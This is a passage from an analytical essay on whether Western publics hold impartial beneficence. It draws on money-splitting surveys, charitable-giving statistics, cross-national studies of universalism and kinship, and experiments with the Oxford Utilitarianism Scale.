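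Splitting money equally between near and distant recipients is only weak evidence of impartial beneficence, because the giver can't keep any of the money. An egoist who would never give away a dollar of her own can divide someone else's money fairly between two people she doesn't care about. The task therefore doesn't measure how she would weigh her own interests against theirs. Enke and his co-authors designed it this way to measure the direction of people's generosity separately from its amount.

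The task also leaves out differences in need. If the stranger were hungry and the cousin comfortable, an impartialist would send nearly everything to the stranger. Someone who still split the money equally because equal shares look fair would be partial to her cousin, yet she would be counted in the data as a full universalist. The grandmother's dilemma included a difference in need, and most people still favoured her grandson.

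Thinking about morality does not seem to make people split the money much more evenly. Cappelen and colleagues asked half their respondents how they would divide the money, and the other half how they would divide it if they did what they thought morally right. The first group gave about 63 percent to the person closer to them, and the second group gave only 0.6 percentage points less. The respondents came from both rich and poor countries, and on average they appear to think it is right to favour their own.

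### How much people give, and how far it travels

Americans gave $617.20 billion to charity in 2025, of which $33.02 billion went to organisations in "international affairs", according to Giving USA's *U.S. charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). The Charities Aid Foundation's *UK Giving Report 2026* (2026) estimates that people in Britain donated £14 billion in 2025. Civil Society's *Charitable giving from Brits fell by 10% to £14bn last year* (2026) reports from the same research that £727 million went to overseas aid and disaster relief. In Germany, *Bilanz des Helfens* (2026), the annual review by the charity association Deutscher Spendenrat, puts December donations at €1.124 billion, or 24 percent of the year's total, which implies about €4.7 billion for the whole year.

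| Country | Private giving in 2025 | Category closest to giving abroad | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $617.2 billion | $33.0 billion (international affairs) | About 5% |
| Britain | £14 billion | £727 million (overseas aid and disaster relief) | About 5% |
| Germany | About €4.7 billion | €658 million (emergency and disaster relief) | About 14% |

The three rows count different things. The American total includes foundations, companies and bequests, and living individuals gave 394 billion dollars of it, so we can't tell what share ordinary households sent abroad. Ainsworth (2025) explains in *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* that "international affairs" covers American charities that describe themselves as working in that field, so it misses money a church collects for a hospital in Malawi. The estimates also change between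 editions. Ainsworth reported 35.54 billion dollars for 2024, but the 2026 edition reports 33.02 billion for 2025 as a rise of 4.1 percent, which implies only about 31.7 billion for 2024. The German category includes disasters at home and leaves out long-term development work, so 14 percent is not the share of German donations that goes abroad.

Even if the true American and British shares were two or three times as large, most of the money would still go to domestic causes. Religious organisations in the United States received more than four times as much as international affairs. In Britain, donations to overseas aid fell from 970 million pounds in 2016 to 727 million in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, and the proportion of donors who gave to it fell from 19 to 11 percent. The 2025 total was about 13 pounds per British adult.

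Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings* (2026) reports that people in the UK gave on average 0.7 percent of their income, compared with 1 percent worldwide. The figures come from another CAF survey, which also counted religious giving and gifts made directly to people in need. If a typical Briton gave 0.7 percent of her income and sent a twentieth of that abroad, about 35 pence of every 1,000 pounds she earned would go overseas.

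Where people give does not depend only on whom they care about. CAF describes most donations as reactive and unplanned, so the totals partly reflect who asked and when. Some donors doubt that money sent abroad arrives, and others give out of gratitude to the hospice that looked after their father. An impartialist might not give at all, from weakness or habit, and still believe that she ought to. But an impartialist who gives has a strong reason to look for the place where the money does the most good, and it would be surprising if that were usually close to home. *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes*, a release about the CAF survey carried by the Australian news agency AAP, reports that 56 percent of people worldwide support charities that work locally and 22 percent support charities that work across many countries. Donors in richer countries, such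 as those in Europe, give a higher share to the latter.

### Whom governments should help first

People express more support for foreign aid in polls than they show for overseas charities in their donations. In a YouGov poll commissioned by the Protestant aid charity Diakonie Katastrophenhilfe (2026), 76 percent of respondents in Germany called humanitarian aid important or very important, but only 41 percent wanted the government to spend more than the 0.2 percent of the federal budget it had planned. Respondents can call aid important without giving anything up, but spending a larger share of the budget on it leaves less for other things. The charity was campaigning against cuts at the time.

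Opposition to aid can rest on a mistake about its size. In early 2025, as the Trump administration was dismantling the US aid agency, the American health policy research organisation KFF asked Americans how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. Their average guess was about a quarter. At first, 58 percent said that the country spent too much on aid, but after hearing that the true figure was about 1 percent, only 34 percent still thought so. Accepting 1 percent reveals little about how much weight a respondent gives to foreigners, though, because even someone who gives them very little may find that amount reasonable when the need abroad is so great.

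People on average put the poor in their own country ahead of the poor elsewhere. Cappelen and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that the government should focus on helping the poor in their country "rather than the poor elsewhere in the world". On a scale where 1 means strong agreement and 2 means agreement, average answers ranged from about 1.3 to 1.7, depending on how evenly people had divided the money. Those who split it most evenly were somewhat more open to helping the poor elsewhere, but still agreed on average that the poor at home should come first. These averages pool all 60 countries, not only Western ones, but they suggest that people who divide money equally in a survey are often not impartial about poverty.

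A strict impartialist could also agree with the statement. She might think that governments know their own citizens' needs best, or that the world's poor do better when every state looks after its own people. Citizens also pay taxes expecting the government to serve them, much as Debbie's students could expect her to treat them equally. People's answers about what a government should do therefore don't quite show whose well-being they think matters more.

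### Moral circles and the order of love

In January 2025 JD Vance, the American vice president, told an interviewer that a Christian loves his family first, then his neighbours, his community and his fellow citizens, and only after that the rest of the world. When critics objected, he referred them to the "ordo amoris", the order in which love is owed, an idea that goes back to Augustine. Pope Francis replied that February in a letter to the American bishops. He wrote that Christian love does not spread outwards from one's own interests in widening circles, and pointed to the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped an injured stranger.

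Neither man was defending impartial beneficence. The Samaritan met one person in need and did not have to choose between him and a relative. Aquinas, the usual authority on the order of love, taught that we should generally do more for those closer to us, but that we should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before our own father, if the father's need is less urgent. He thus gave those closer to us a weight above 1, but a limited one, which is closer to the 62/38 split than to the impartialist's equal division or a rule that strangers get what is left over.

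How people divide money is a better guide to public opinion on this than whether they liked Vance's remark, because their views of him and of immigration would affect their answers. The average respondent puts relatives ahead of other citizens and citizens ahead of foreigners, as Vance did. Cappelen and colleagues found that favouritism was strongest towards family in 55 of their 60 countries. But most people give the distant person a good deal of the money, and few give nothing.

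*Ideological Differences in the Expanse of the Moral Circle* (Waytz, Iyer, Young and colleagues, 2019), which resurfaced during the dispute, found that American liberals expressed more concern than conservatives for friends relative to family, and for the world relative to the nation. In one experiment, participants saw 16 nested circles, which widened from immediate family through friends, compatriots and all humanity to animals, plants, rocks and finally everything that exists. They clicked on a circle to mark how far their moral concern reached. The researchers turned each group's clicks into a heat map, with the most often chosen areas shown brightest. The conservatives' map was brightest near the centre and the liberals' towards the edge.

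The picture maps the outer limits of people's concern, not how much they cared about anyone within those limits. It circulated widely online as proof that liberals care more about strangers, or even rocks, than about their own families, but this is a misreading. Under the instructions, choosing a circle included all the smaller ones inside it, so someone who clicked on "all mammals" had included her mother and her children as well as whales. A separate task in the same experiment measured how much people cared by having them distribute 100 "moral units" among the circles, but the picture doesn't show those answers.

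It would be hard to identify an impartialist even with that task. Someone who gives 20 units to her immediate family and 20 to the rest of humanity has treated the two circles equally, but the first contains perhaps five people and the second about eight billion, so she has favoured her family by a factor of more than a billion per person. People can also include a stranger or a whale in their moral circle while giving its good far less weight than their daughter's, so a wide circle implies at most something like equal moral standing.

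In all five countries that Enke and colleagues surveyed, people on the left divided money and trust more evenly between close and distant people than those on the right did. The correlation between political position and even division was 0.25 overall, ranging from 0.19 in France to 0.29 in the United States. Political position therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the differences between people. The data don't support the idea that one side prefers strangers to its own family. Enke and colleagues describe giving more to the more distant person as "largely counterfactual".

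### Majorities for global redistribution

The strongest evidence that Western publics are more impartial than all this suggests comes from *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2023). The paper draws on surveys of about 40,000 people in 20 countries, and on more detailed surveys of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The main proposal was a worldwide limit on carbon emissions. Companies would pay for the right to emit, and the proceeds would provide every adult on Earth with the same cash income. The poorest people would gain a lot, while the typical person in a rich country would lose money, and respondents could see an estimate of that loss. Even so, 76 percent of the Europeans and 54 percent of the Americans supported the plan. A global tax on millionaires that would partly fund poor countries was even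 more popular.

People often tell pollsters what sounds good, so the researchers tested whether support for the global policies was sincere. In a list experiment, participants said only how many policies on a list they supported, so nobody could tell what they thought about any particular one. The researchers compared the totals from people whose list did or did not include the global plan, and found no sign that people had exaggerated their support. Majorities were also willing to sign a petition after learning that the results would go to the head of their government. When participants chose between political platforms, a platform was more popular if it included one of the global policies. Participants could also pledge part of a possible lottery prize to charity, and the researchers took the results as further evidence of universalistic attitudes.

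This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public wants its government to help only its own citizens. But supporting a shared policy doesn't require much impartiality, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a Frenchwoman counts a compatriot's well-being at one tenth of her own and a poor foreigner's at one twentieth. Suppose also that a euro does ten times as much good for the foreigner as for her or any other French person.

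Suppose a French voter values a foreigner's good at one twentieth of her own and a compatriot's at one tenth. If she gives away a euro on her own, she loses 1 unit of good and a foreigner gains 10, which she counts as half a unit, so she keeps the euro. If she votes on a policy under which she and a million compatriots each give a euro, she still loses 1 unit. Her compatriots lose a million, which she counts as 100,000, and foreigners gain about ten million, which she counts as 500,000, so she should vote for the policy. In a large population her own loss hardly affects the result, and her vote depends on how she weighs foreigners against other French people. Impartial beneficence would require her to give the euro whether or not anybody else did.

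Her vote is also very unlikely to decide the outcome, so she gives up little more by supporting the plan than by filling in a questionnaire. In the case of the millionaires' tax, other people would pay. She may also have reasons unrelated to beneficence. A carbon limit protects her own grandchildren from a hotter climate. She may think that rich countries caused the problem and owe compensation, which is a special obligation based on past conduct.

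Support for such policies also depends heavily on how they work. Enke and colleagues found that people on the right were as likely as people on the left to support redistribution or environmental protection when it was local. The same person may back a global plan with rules that bind every country and reject a transfer from her own government to a foreign one. Both answers are sincere, but we can't infer from either how much weight she gives to a stranger when nobody else is contributing.

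Thomas Nagel argued for a moral division of labour in which institutions should treat people impartially, partly so that individuals are free to put their families and projects first. Someone who agrees can vote for a worldwide income, willingly pay the higher taxes, and still spend what is left on her grandson's car without contradicting herself. Many of the people surveyed by Fabre and his co-authors may be like her.

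## Whether Western publics are more impartial than others

The Americans, Australians, Swedes, Germans and French whom Enke and his co-authors surveyed all shared about 40 percent with the more distant person. Those figures can't show whether Westerners are unusual without comparable figures from non-Western countries. Many psychologists expected people in rich Western countries to be unusually fair to strangers. Cappelen and colleagues call this a "folk wisdom" of cultural psychology, based on small samples and indirect measures. Joseph Henrich, who coined the WEIRD label with Heine and Norenzayan, has developed the fullest version of this view with the economist Jonathan Schulz and others, tracing Western impartiality to the history of the family.

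### The kinship hypothesis

For most of recorded history, people in much of the world depended on extended families and clans for land, work, protection and marriage partners. People in such societies benefit from being loyal to relatives and wary of everyone else, and they raise their children to be the same. Henrich, Schulz and their co-authors think that the medieval Church disrupted this pattern in Western Europe. From about the sixth century, the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, forbade marriage between cousins, and at its strictest even between sixth cousins. Clans that could no longer marry among themselves slowly broke up into small households. Their members moved away and had to trade, study and worship with people they weren't related to, so rules that applied to everyone became more useful than loyalty to a family. If this is right, people should be more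 impartial the longer their ancestors lived under the Western Church and the looser their family ties are today.

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction in *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation*. They combined 24 psychological measures with historical data on exposure to the Church and the strength of kinship ties, and found the expected pattern across countries, among regions of Europe, and among individuals from different cultural backgrounds. One measure was unpaid parking tickets among United Nations diplomats in New York when immunity protected them from the consequences. Diplomats from countries with strong kinship ties left more tickets unpaid. In a 2010 study of 15 populations, many of them small and remote, Henrich and others found that people who bought more of their food in markets made fairer offers to anonymous strangers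 in experiments with money.

This evidence bears only indirectly on impartial beneficence. A diplomat who pays his parking fines is honest with strangers and respects rules that benefit people he will never meet, but he may still leave everything he owns to his children. Henrich and Schulz set out to explain "impersonal prosociality", which covers honesty, trust and cooperation with strangers. A population could show high levels of all three and still give a brother several times as much weight as a stranger when choosing which of them to give money to.

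### Sixty countries

Cappelen and his co-authors tested the idea more directly, by having people divide money between someone close and someone distant. Gallup asked their questions to nationally representative samples in 60 countries during its 2020 World Poll, and 63,788 people answered at least one of them. These countries contain 85 percent of the world's population, and only 13 of them are rich and Western. Interviewers telephoned people between September 2020 and February 2021, except in India and Pakistan, where they interviewed people in person.

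The task resembled the American one, but the imaginary sum was 1,000 dollars, or a local amount adjusted for national income. Each respondent answered two of five questions about dividing the money between a random stranger from their own country and someone closer to them: a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background. Everyone then divided the money between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

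The closer person received 63.4 percent of the money on average, which implies that respondents gave that person's well-being about 1.7 times the weight of the stranger's, if well-being grows with the logarithm of money. About 27 percent of respondents split the money equally overall. Another 60 percent gave the closer person more than half but not everything, 6 percent always gave that person everything, and 7 percent gave slightly more to the stranger.

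The share of consistent universalists is probably smaller than 27 percent. Interviewers asked each respondent only two of the five domestic questions, chosen at random, so about 60 percent never had to choose between a relative and a stranger, and about 30 percent got neither the question about a relative nor the one about a friend. In most countries, people favoured relatives most and friends second. Someone who split the money equally between a stranger and a member of her church, and between a stranger and a neighbour, might have answered differently about her sister. "Half" is also an easy answer to give over the telephone, and half of all decisions were equal splits.

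The averages differed a good deal between countries.

| Country | Share for the more distant person | Implied weight on the closer person |
|---|---|---|
| China, India and Israel | About 26% | 2.8 to 1 |
| All respondents | About 37% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Ethiopia | About 46% | 1.2 to 1 |

If the kinship hypothesis explained most of the differences, we would expect Western countries to rank near the top for dividing money evenly. The next table gives the ranks of the 13 rich Western countries, with 1 being the most even division, along with the highest- and lowest-ranked countries for comparison.

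| Place among 60 | Countries |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Ethiopia, Zambia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Brazil |
| 17 to 20 | Norway, the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom |
| Between 26 and 36 | Australia (26), Portugal (28), Canada (29), Italy (31), Switzerland (33), Spain (36) |
| 40 to 42 | Greece, France, Germany |
| 56 to 60 | Uganda, Algeria, India, Israel, China |

The 13 Western countries have an average rank of 29, close to the 30th or 31st place expected of 13 countries drawn at random. The United States and Britain are in the upper middle, while France and Germany are in the bottom third. Most Latin American and sub-Saharan African countries rank above them, though Uganda is near the bottom. East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe mostly rank low. Westerners therefore look impartial next to Chinese or Indian respondents. This may partly explain the folk wisdom that Westerners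 are more impartial, since many studies in cultural psychology compare Americans with East Asians.

Small differences in rank mean little. In the earlier survey of rich countries, the Germans and the French shared slightly more with the distant person than the Americans did, but here they shared less. The tasks differed, because the earlier averages also included the trust points, but any sizable real gap should have shown up in both. The gap of 20 percentage points between China and Ethiopia is much harder to dismiss.

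Richer countries were slightly less universalist. The correlation between national income and the average share for the distant person was −0.24, and a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about 7 percent of the time. African countries account for only part of this correlation. The correlation was −0.43 for divisions within a country and practically zero for divisions between a compatriot and a foreigner. Within countries, people with higher incomes also shared a little less with the more distant person.

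Nationality is a poor predictor of how impartial a particular person is. Differences between countries accounted for 8.4 percent of the variation in people's answers. Some of the rest is noise, since a person who answers three questions on the telephone might answer differently the next day, but clearly many Ethiopians are partial and many Chinese split the money equally.

### Results that favour the hypothesis

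Western Europeans did stand out as particularly generous to the foreigner when they divided money between a compatriot and a foreigner. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more even-handed among their own citizens than across borders. This difference is relevant to impartial beneficence because a strict impartialist gives no weight to nationality. Supporters of the kinship hypothesis could reasonably say that this is the impartiality they had in mind, since it concerns two strangers, not relatives.

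Another, less flattering explanation is that respondents may not have kept in mind the interviewer's statement that both recipients had the same standard of living. A Dutchwoman who thinks of "someone from anywhere in the world" may picture a person much poorer than her neighbours, and a Kenyan may picture a person much richer. If so, some of the Western generosity is a response to imagined need. Giving to a poorer person is compatible with impartial beneficence, but it would not show that Western Europeans care less about nationality than others do.

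Countries with looser kinship ties tended to be more universalist. Cappelen and colleagues compared each country's average universalism with several of its characteristics, first directly and then with national income held constant.

| Characteristic of the country | Correlation with universalism | With income held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
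| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ancestors relied on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The table includes irrigation because of a similar theory. Farmers who grow wetland rice have to build and maintain canals with their neighbours, which may have taught them to put the local group first, while farmers who rely on rain can manage more independently.

Kinship can affect universalism without the West being more universalist than the rest of the world. Loose family ties are common in rich countries and are associated with more universalism, but higher income is itself associated with slightly less. These tendencies partly cancel out, so the direct correlation between ancestral kinship and universalism is weak enough to be due to chance. The relationship is clear only among countries of similar income.

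Whether we should hold income constant depends on why the West became rich. In his 2020 book, *The WEIRDest People in the World*, Henrich argues that the break-up of the clans also helped to make the West prosperous. Income would then be one of the effects of loose kinship, and controlling for an effect can distort the estimate of its cause's influence. On his account, the direct correlation of −0.18 may be the better guide to how much kinship changed universalism overall. Someone who thinks that the West became rich for other reasons has better grounds for preferring −0.42. The data can't show which view is right, and Cappelen and his co-authors say that the correlations don't establish whether any of these characteristics causes universalism.

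The correlation with Christianity is the strongest in the table, but it offers less support for the theory than it seems to. Missionaries and colonisers brought Christianity to many of the most universalist countries, such as Brazil, Zambia and Peru, centuries after the Church began to ban cousin marriage in Europe. Ethiopia, which ranks first, has had Christian communities since the fourth century, but their church was never part of the Western one. Christianity may affect universalism through its teaching about strangers, and not only through the medieval Church's effect on clans.

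In rich Western countries, college graduates shared more with the distant person than other people did, but in poor and middle-income countries they shared less. Education made no measurable difference in rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and South Korea. People in big cities were also more universalist than others in the rich West and less so in poorer countries. Comparing educated Westerners with educated people elsewhere would therefore make Western publics look more impartial, relative to others, than they are. Psychologists have made many such comparisons because students are the easiest people to recruit.

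Universalists also tended to favour left-wing policies, but mainly in rich countries, and the link was about twice as strong in the West as in other rich countries. So it is mostly in the West that people who split money evenly also argue publicly for immigration and aid. This may have made impartiality look like a Western trait, when only the connection between impartiality, university education and politics is distinctively Western.

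Cappelen and his co-authors also tested whether people who had lived longer under democracy, the D in WEIRD, were more universalist. They compared age groups within countries, since countries became democratic at different times, and migrants to the same country who had come from different ones. Both comparisons linked democracy to universalism. Across age groups, each extra point on a ten-point democracy scale, averaged over a person's life, went with 0.38 percentage points more for the distant person. A whole life at the top of the scale instead of the bottom would add less than four points, compared with the 20-point gap between China and Ethiopia. Among migrants, the effect appeared only when they divided money within the country they now lived in, not between a compatriot and a foreigner.

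### Flipped answers and imaginary money

In 11 percent of decisions, respondents gave the stranger more than the closer person. Some may have meant to, but Cappelen and his co-authors suspected that many had misunderstood the question or that an interviewer had recorded the amount for the wrong recipient. A respondent who wanted to give her brother everything would then appear in the data as giving everything to a stranger.

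They checked this against another question in the Gallup poll, whether the respondent had helped a stranger in the past month. Among people who gave the stranger up to half of the money, those who gave more were also more likely to have helped someone. Above half, those who gave more were less likely to have helped, including people who had supposedly given the stranger nearly everything. This makes sense if their answers were reversed.

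The researchers therefore reversed some answers, so that a gift of 100 percent to the more distant person became a gift of 100 percent to the closer one. They did this only for respondents who never gave the closer person more than half and who gave the more distant person more than half in at least half of their decisions. This changed the answers of 4,328 people, or 6.8 percent of the sample. The most common pattern among them was giving everything to the more distant person every time.

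This recoding makes the world look less impartial. By my arithmetic, it can't have lowered the average share for the distant person by more than 6.8 percentage points, because it affected only 6.8 percent of people and could lower each of their figures by at most 100 points. Without it, the average would be at most about 44 percent, still short of an equal split.

The rule only works in one direction. If interviewers mixed up the recipients for people who favoured their family, they presumably also did so for some who favoured strangers, and those people now look partial. As a check, the researchers removed the suspicious respondents and, for each of them, a respondent from the same country with the mirror-image answer. The results were almost identical. The raw answers also led to very similar conclusions, except that the relationship with a lifetime of democracy, the most fragile result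 in the paper, was no longer distinguishable from chance.

Hypothetical money is a bigger problem for comparisons between countries than within one. The tests that compared hypothetical splits with paid ones, and with reported donations, took place only in the United States. If Americans exaggerate their fairness to a pollster by five dollars and Zambians by fifteen, the ranking would be wrong even if each country's answers predicted behaviour within that country. Cappelen and his co-authors concede that they can't rule this out, but note that most interviews took place by telephone, where people have less reason to show off than face to face. People in countries with higher universalism were also more likely to say they had helped a stranger (a correlation of 0.36), and in separate surveys they distinguished less between close and distant groups when asked whom they trusted. Neither relationship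 would be likely if the answers were mostly politeness, but helping a stranger is also self-reported, so a country where people like to appear generous might score high on both.

People in different countries may understand "a person in your family" differently. A German may think of her daughter, while a Ghanaian may think of a second cousin he rarely sees. Respondents with large families might then share more with the stranger because they had a less close relative in mind, not because they cared more about strangers. This would lower the West's ranking, so it is the objection that most helps the kinship hypothesis. It doesn't apply to the question about compatriots and foreigners, in which Western Europe did better.

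People everywhere seem to have answered the question as a moral one, since those asked what would be morally right gave almost the same answers as those asked what they would do. Each respondent heard only one version, so nobody had to worry about being consistent. Some people who got the moral question were also told that both recipients were equally good people, in case they favoured relatives because they thought them more deserving, but this made no clear difference either. Enke and colleagues conclude that most of the variation in universalism reflects disagreement about what is right, rather than a failure to live up to a shared ideal of equal treatment. But the gifts were hypothetical, and people asked what they would do may simply have said what they think they should do.

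### Cooperation across borders

In *National Parochialism Is Ubiquitous across 42 Nations around the World* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues used real stakes to measure favouritism towards compatriots. About 18,000 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country, partners from other countries, and partners of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with their compatriots whether or not others could see their decisions, and did so to a similar degree across the countries, including Western ones.

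The two tasks measure different things, so this result need not contradict the finding that Western Europeans are unusually even-handed towards foreigners. A player in a prisoner's dilemma loses money if he cooperates and his partner doesn't, so he may favour compatriots because he expects them to cooperate, not because he thinks their well-being matters more. Someone who divides a gift between two strangers doesn't face this risk. The players also came from online panels, while Gallup's samples were representative. A cautious reading is that any extra concern Western Europeans have for foreigners doesn't reliably make them more likely than other people to cooperate with foreigners.

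*Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of trust in politicians among nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. They read about leaders who took different sides on questions such as whether to keep medicine for their own citizens or send it wherever it would do the most good. Overall, participants trusted the impartial leader more, both when they rated the leaders and when they chose one to handle money for a charity. They had less trust in leaders who accepted instrumental harm.

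The result extends a finding from the American vignettes, in which people preferred an impartial woman as president and a partial one as a wife. It suggests that people in many countries admire impartiality in public office. But a Brazilian who trusts a leader for sending medicine abroad may not be willing to send her own savings there, or think the leader had a duty to send the medicine. The study compared trust in two kinds of leader, so it didn't measure how many people in each country hold the impartial view themselves.

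### When Oxford scale scores can be compared

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has five items on impartial beneficence, including one about a duty to donate a spare kidney. The scale exists in many languages, but psychologists can't simply compare average scores across them to find out which countries' publics are more impartial.

To see why, suppose that a person's answer to an item depends on her real attitude in this way:

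answer = τ + λ × attitude + random error

Here λ is how much the answer to an item changes with the attitude, and τ is the answer that someone with an attitude of zero would give. Suppose a translator translates the English phrase "feel obliged" as a milder expression in another language. People reading the translation will agree with the item more readily, so τ rises even though nobody's attitude has changed. The average score rises by a tenth of a point if τ is half a point higher for one of the five items, and by half a point if τ is that much higher for all five. The country then looks more impartial because of the translation.

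Psychologists call a scale "invariant" when these numbers are the same in each group. If only λ is the same, they can compare relationships, such as whether younger people score higher in both countries. To compare averages, they also need τ to be the same, or nearly the same for enough of the items. *Measurement Invariance of the Moral Vitalism Scale Across 28 Cultural Groups* examines a scale that measures whether people see good and evil as real forces. A strict test gave only marginal support even for a partly equal λ. A more lenient method found enough similarity in both λ and τ for the researchers to conclude that averages could be compared.

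Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, warn against ranking populations by their Oxford scores without evidence of the scale's structural validity. Researchers had previously validated the scale only with Mechanical Turk workers, professional philosophers and Turkish students. Oshiro's team used data from a large international study of moral reasoning, whose organisers had translated the scale into other languages and then back into English to catch mistakes. The team analysed 15 versions, each with at least 400 respondents, reported on each separately, and tested for invariance between the languages.

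Spanish is a promising case because one version of the scale can be used in many countries. *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a paper on a Spanish adaptation, describes tests with 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia. The scale was invariant across the three countries, which gives researchers some basis for comparing Spaniards with Chileans and Colombians. However, two thirds of the participants were women and their average age was 33, so a comparison of these samples may not hold for the three publics.

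The largest Latin American sample may not represent the region well, despite its size. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2021) collected data from 15,420 people in ten countries, but 14,443 of them were Argentines, and Honduras and Panama supplied fewer than 40 people each. The study recruited participants through the social media accounts of two science outreach projects, one of them connected to TED talks. Argentines who follow such accounts are unlikely to be typical of the country.

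The study is more useful for checking whether the scale means something similar in Argentina and the United States. Participants judged five dilemmas about the pandemic, such as whether to give ventilators to younger patients first and whether to let a laboratory inflict severe pain on rodents to speed up a vaccine. In the Latin American sample, people who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to support strong public health measures but did not want to sacrifice the interests of the old or of animals. The researchers then repeated the study with 1,300 Americans who matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity, and found the same pattern. Agreement with impartial beneficence therefore seems to go with similar opinions in both places, but these relationships don't show whether one public agrees with it more than the other.

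China has the lowest universalism in the money task. In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied just over 1,000 Chinese people in four online samples with average ages between 23 and 25. They began from the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's image of Chinese society as ripples around a stone thrown into a lake, in which obligations weaken with distance from the centre. Participants placed 18 kinds of people into circles of moral concern. They put family and close friends in the centre, fellow citizens and respected groups next, foreigners and stigmatised groups at the fringes, and murderers outside. Zhao and colleagues note that this order resembles the one found among Americans.

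In one of the studies, 76 participants saw a picture of the Earth and read a text about the human family, while 75 others saw a blank image and read a description of it. Both groups then answered the items on impartial beneficence. The table compares their averages with the one that *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (Carron, Blanc and colleagues, 2023) reports for 552 people who answered a French version. The Chinese researchers used six answer options and the French ones seven, so the last column shows how far each average lies between the lowest and highest possible scores.

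| Sample | Scale | Average | Position between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| French participants | 1–7 | 4.10 | 52% |
| Chinese participants, blank image | 1–6 | 2.80 | 36% |
| Chinese participants, picture of the Earth | 1–6 | 3.34 | 47% |

The French sample scored higher than either Chinese group, which is consistent with the money task, where France came 41st and China last. But a picture and a short text closed about two thirds of the gap. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, since the text praised the human family and the next question was how they would uphold it. Either way, an average that moves so much after a few minutes of reading is a poor basis for ranking two countries, especially when neither sample is nationally representative. The six-option scale also has no neutral answer, so people without an opinion have to lean one way.

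The scale may also measure something different in China. Acceptance of impartial beneficence correlated only weakly with acceptance of instrumental harm among the lay Americans whom Kahane and colleagues surveyed (0.14) and in Navajas's Latin American sample (0.13), but the correlations were 0.54, 0.60 and 0.73 in three of the Chinese samples. Zhao and colleagues point out that professional philosophers in the West also link the two, and take this as a sign that both ideas belong to utilitarianism. Another possible explanation is that agreeing with any of the nine items counts as utilitarian, so people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both parts of the scale. If that tendency is more common in one country than another, it will raise that country's average for impartial beneficence even if its people are no more impartial.

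## Whether reflection and argument make people more impartial

A defender of impartial beneficence can accept that few people hold the view today but argue that many more would if they thought about it carefully. This argument has three premises.

1. People favour their relatives and compatriots mainly because of quick intuitions that they have never examined.
2. If they examined those intuitions, with enough time and the best arguments, many more of them would accept impartial beneficence.
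3. What people would accept after careful thought matters more than what they tell a researcher on the telephone.

Experiments can test the claims about intuition and the effects of thinking, but they can't settle the last premise, which is a philosophical claim about which of a person's opinions deserves more attention. Even if all three are true, people who would become impartialists after a year of study aren't impartialists yet, so strong impartialism would still be a minority view, though one with better prospects than the surveys suggest.

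The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks that we make moral judgements with a fast, emotional system and a slow, deliberate one. On his account, people who refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five others are following a gut reaction, while people who would push him have reasoned their way past it. When experimenters hurry participants or give them a second mental task to do at the same time, fewer accept the sacrifice. If utilitarian judgements in general come from reasoning, more reasoning should also make people more impartial.

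### Relying on intuition or on reason

Nearly all the evidence for Greene's theory concerns instrumental harm. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, gave both parts of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 970 Mechanical Turk workers in three studies. Before answering, half the participants read that many people believe emotion leads to good decisions, and were told to rely on emotion rather than reason. The other half read the same text with emotion and reason swapped. The second study used a longer text that referred to intuition. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7.

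| Study (participants) | Instrumental harm: intuition | Instrumental harm: reason | Impartial beneficence: intuition | Impartial beneficence: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (263) | 3.54 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| 2 (246) | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| 3 (461) | 3.82 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.28 |

Participants who relied on reason accepted instrumental harm more readily than those who relied on intuition in all three studies, by about half a point or more. On impartial beneficence, the two groups never differed by more than 0.13 points, and the intuitive group scored higher in two of the three studies. The second study was the least clear, because the contrast between the two parts of the scale fell just short of statistical significance. Across all three, the groups averaged 4.23 and 4.22 on impartial beneficence. With this many participants, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 points, so there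 could be a small effect but probably not a large one.

Participants who relied on reason did not score higher on impartial beneficence, so people seem to favour their own about as much after a few minutes' thought as they do on impulse. Capraro and his co-authors suggest that favouring friends and family was so useful to our ancestors that the tendency withstands deliberation. A defender of impartialism might welcome this explanation, since a tendency can withstand deliberation and still be a bias, but she could then no longer claim that people would become impartial if they only stopped to think.

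The result is weaker evidence about kinship than it seems, because only one of the five items concerns favouring people close to us. Most of the others concern how much we should sacrifice. Intuition could also have opposing effects on scores for these items, if pity for a stranger raises them as much as attachment to one's own comfort lowers them.

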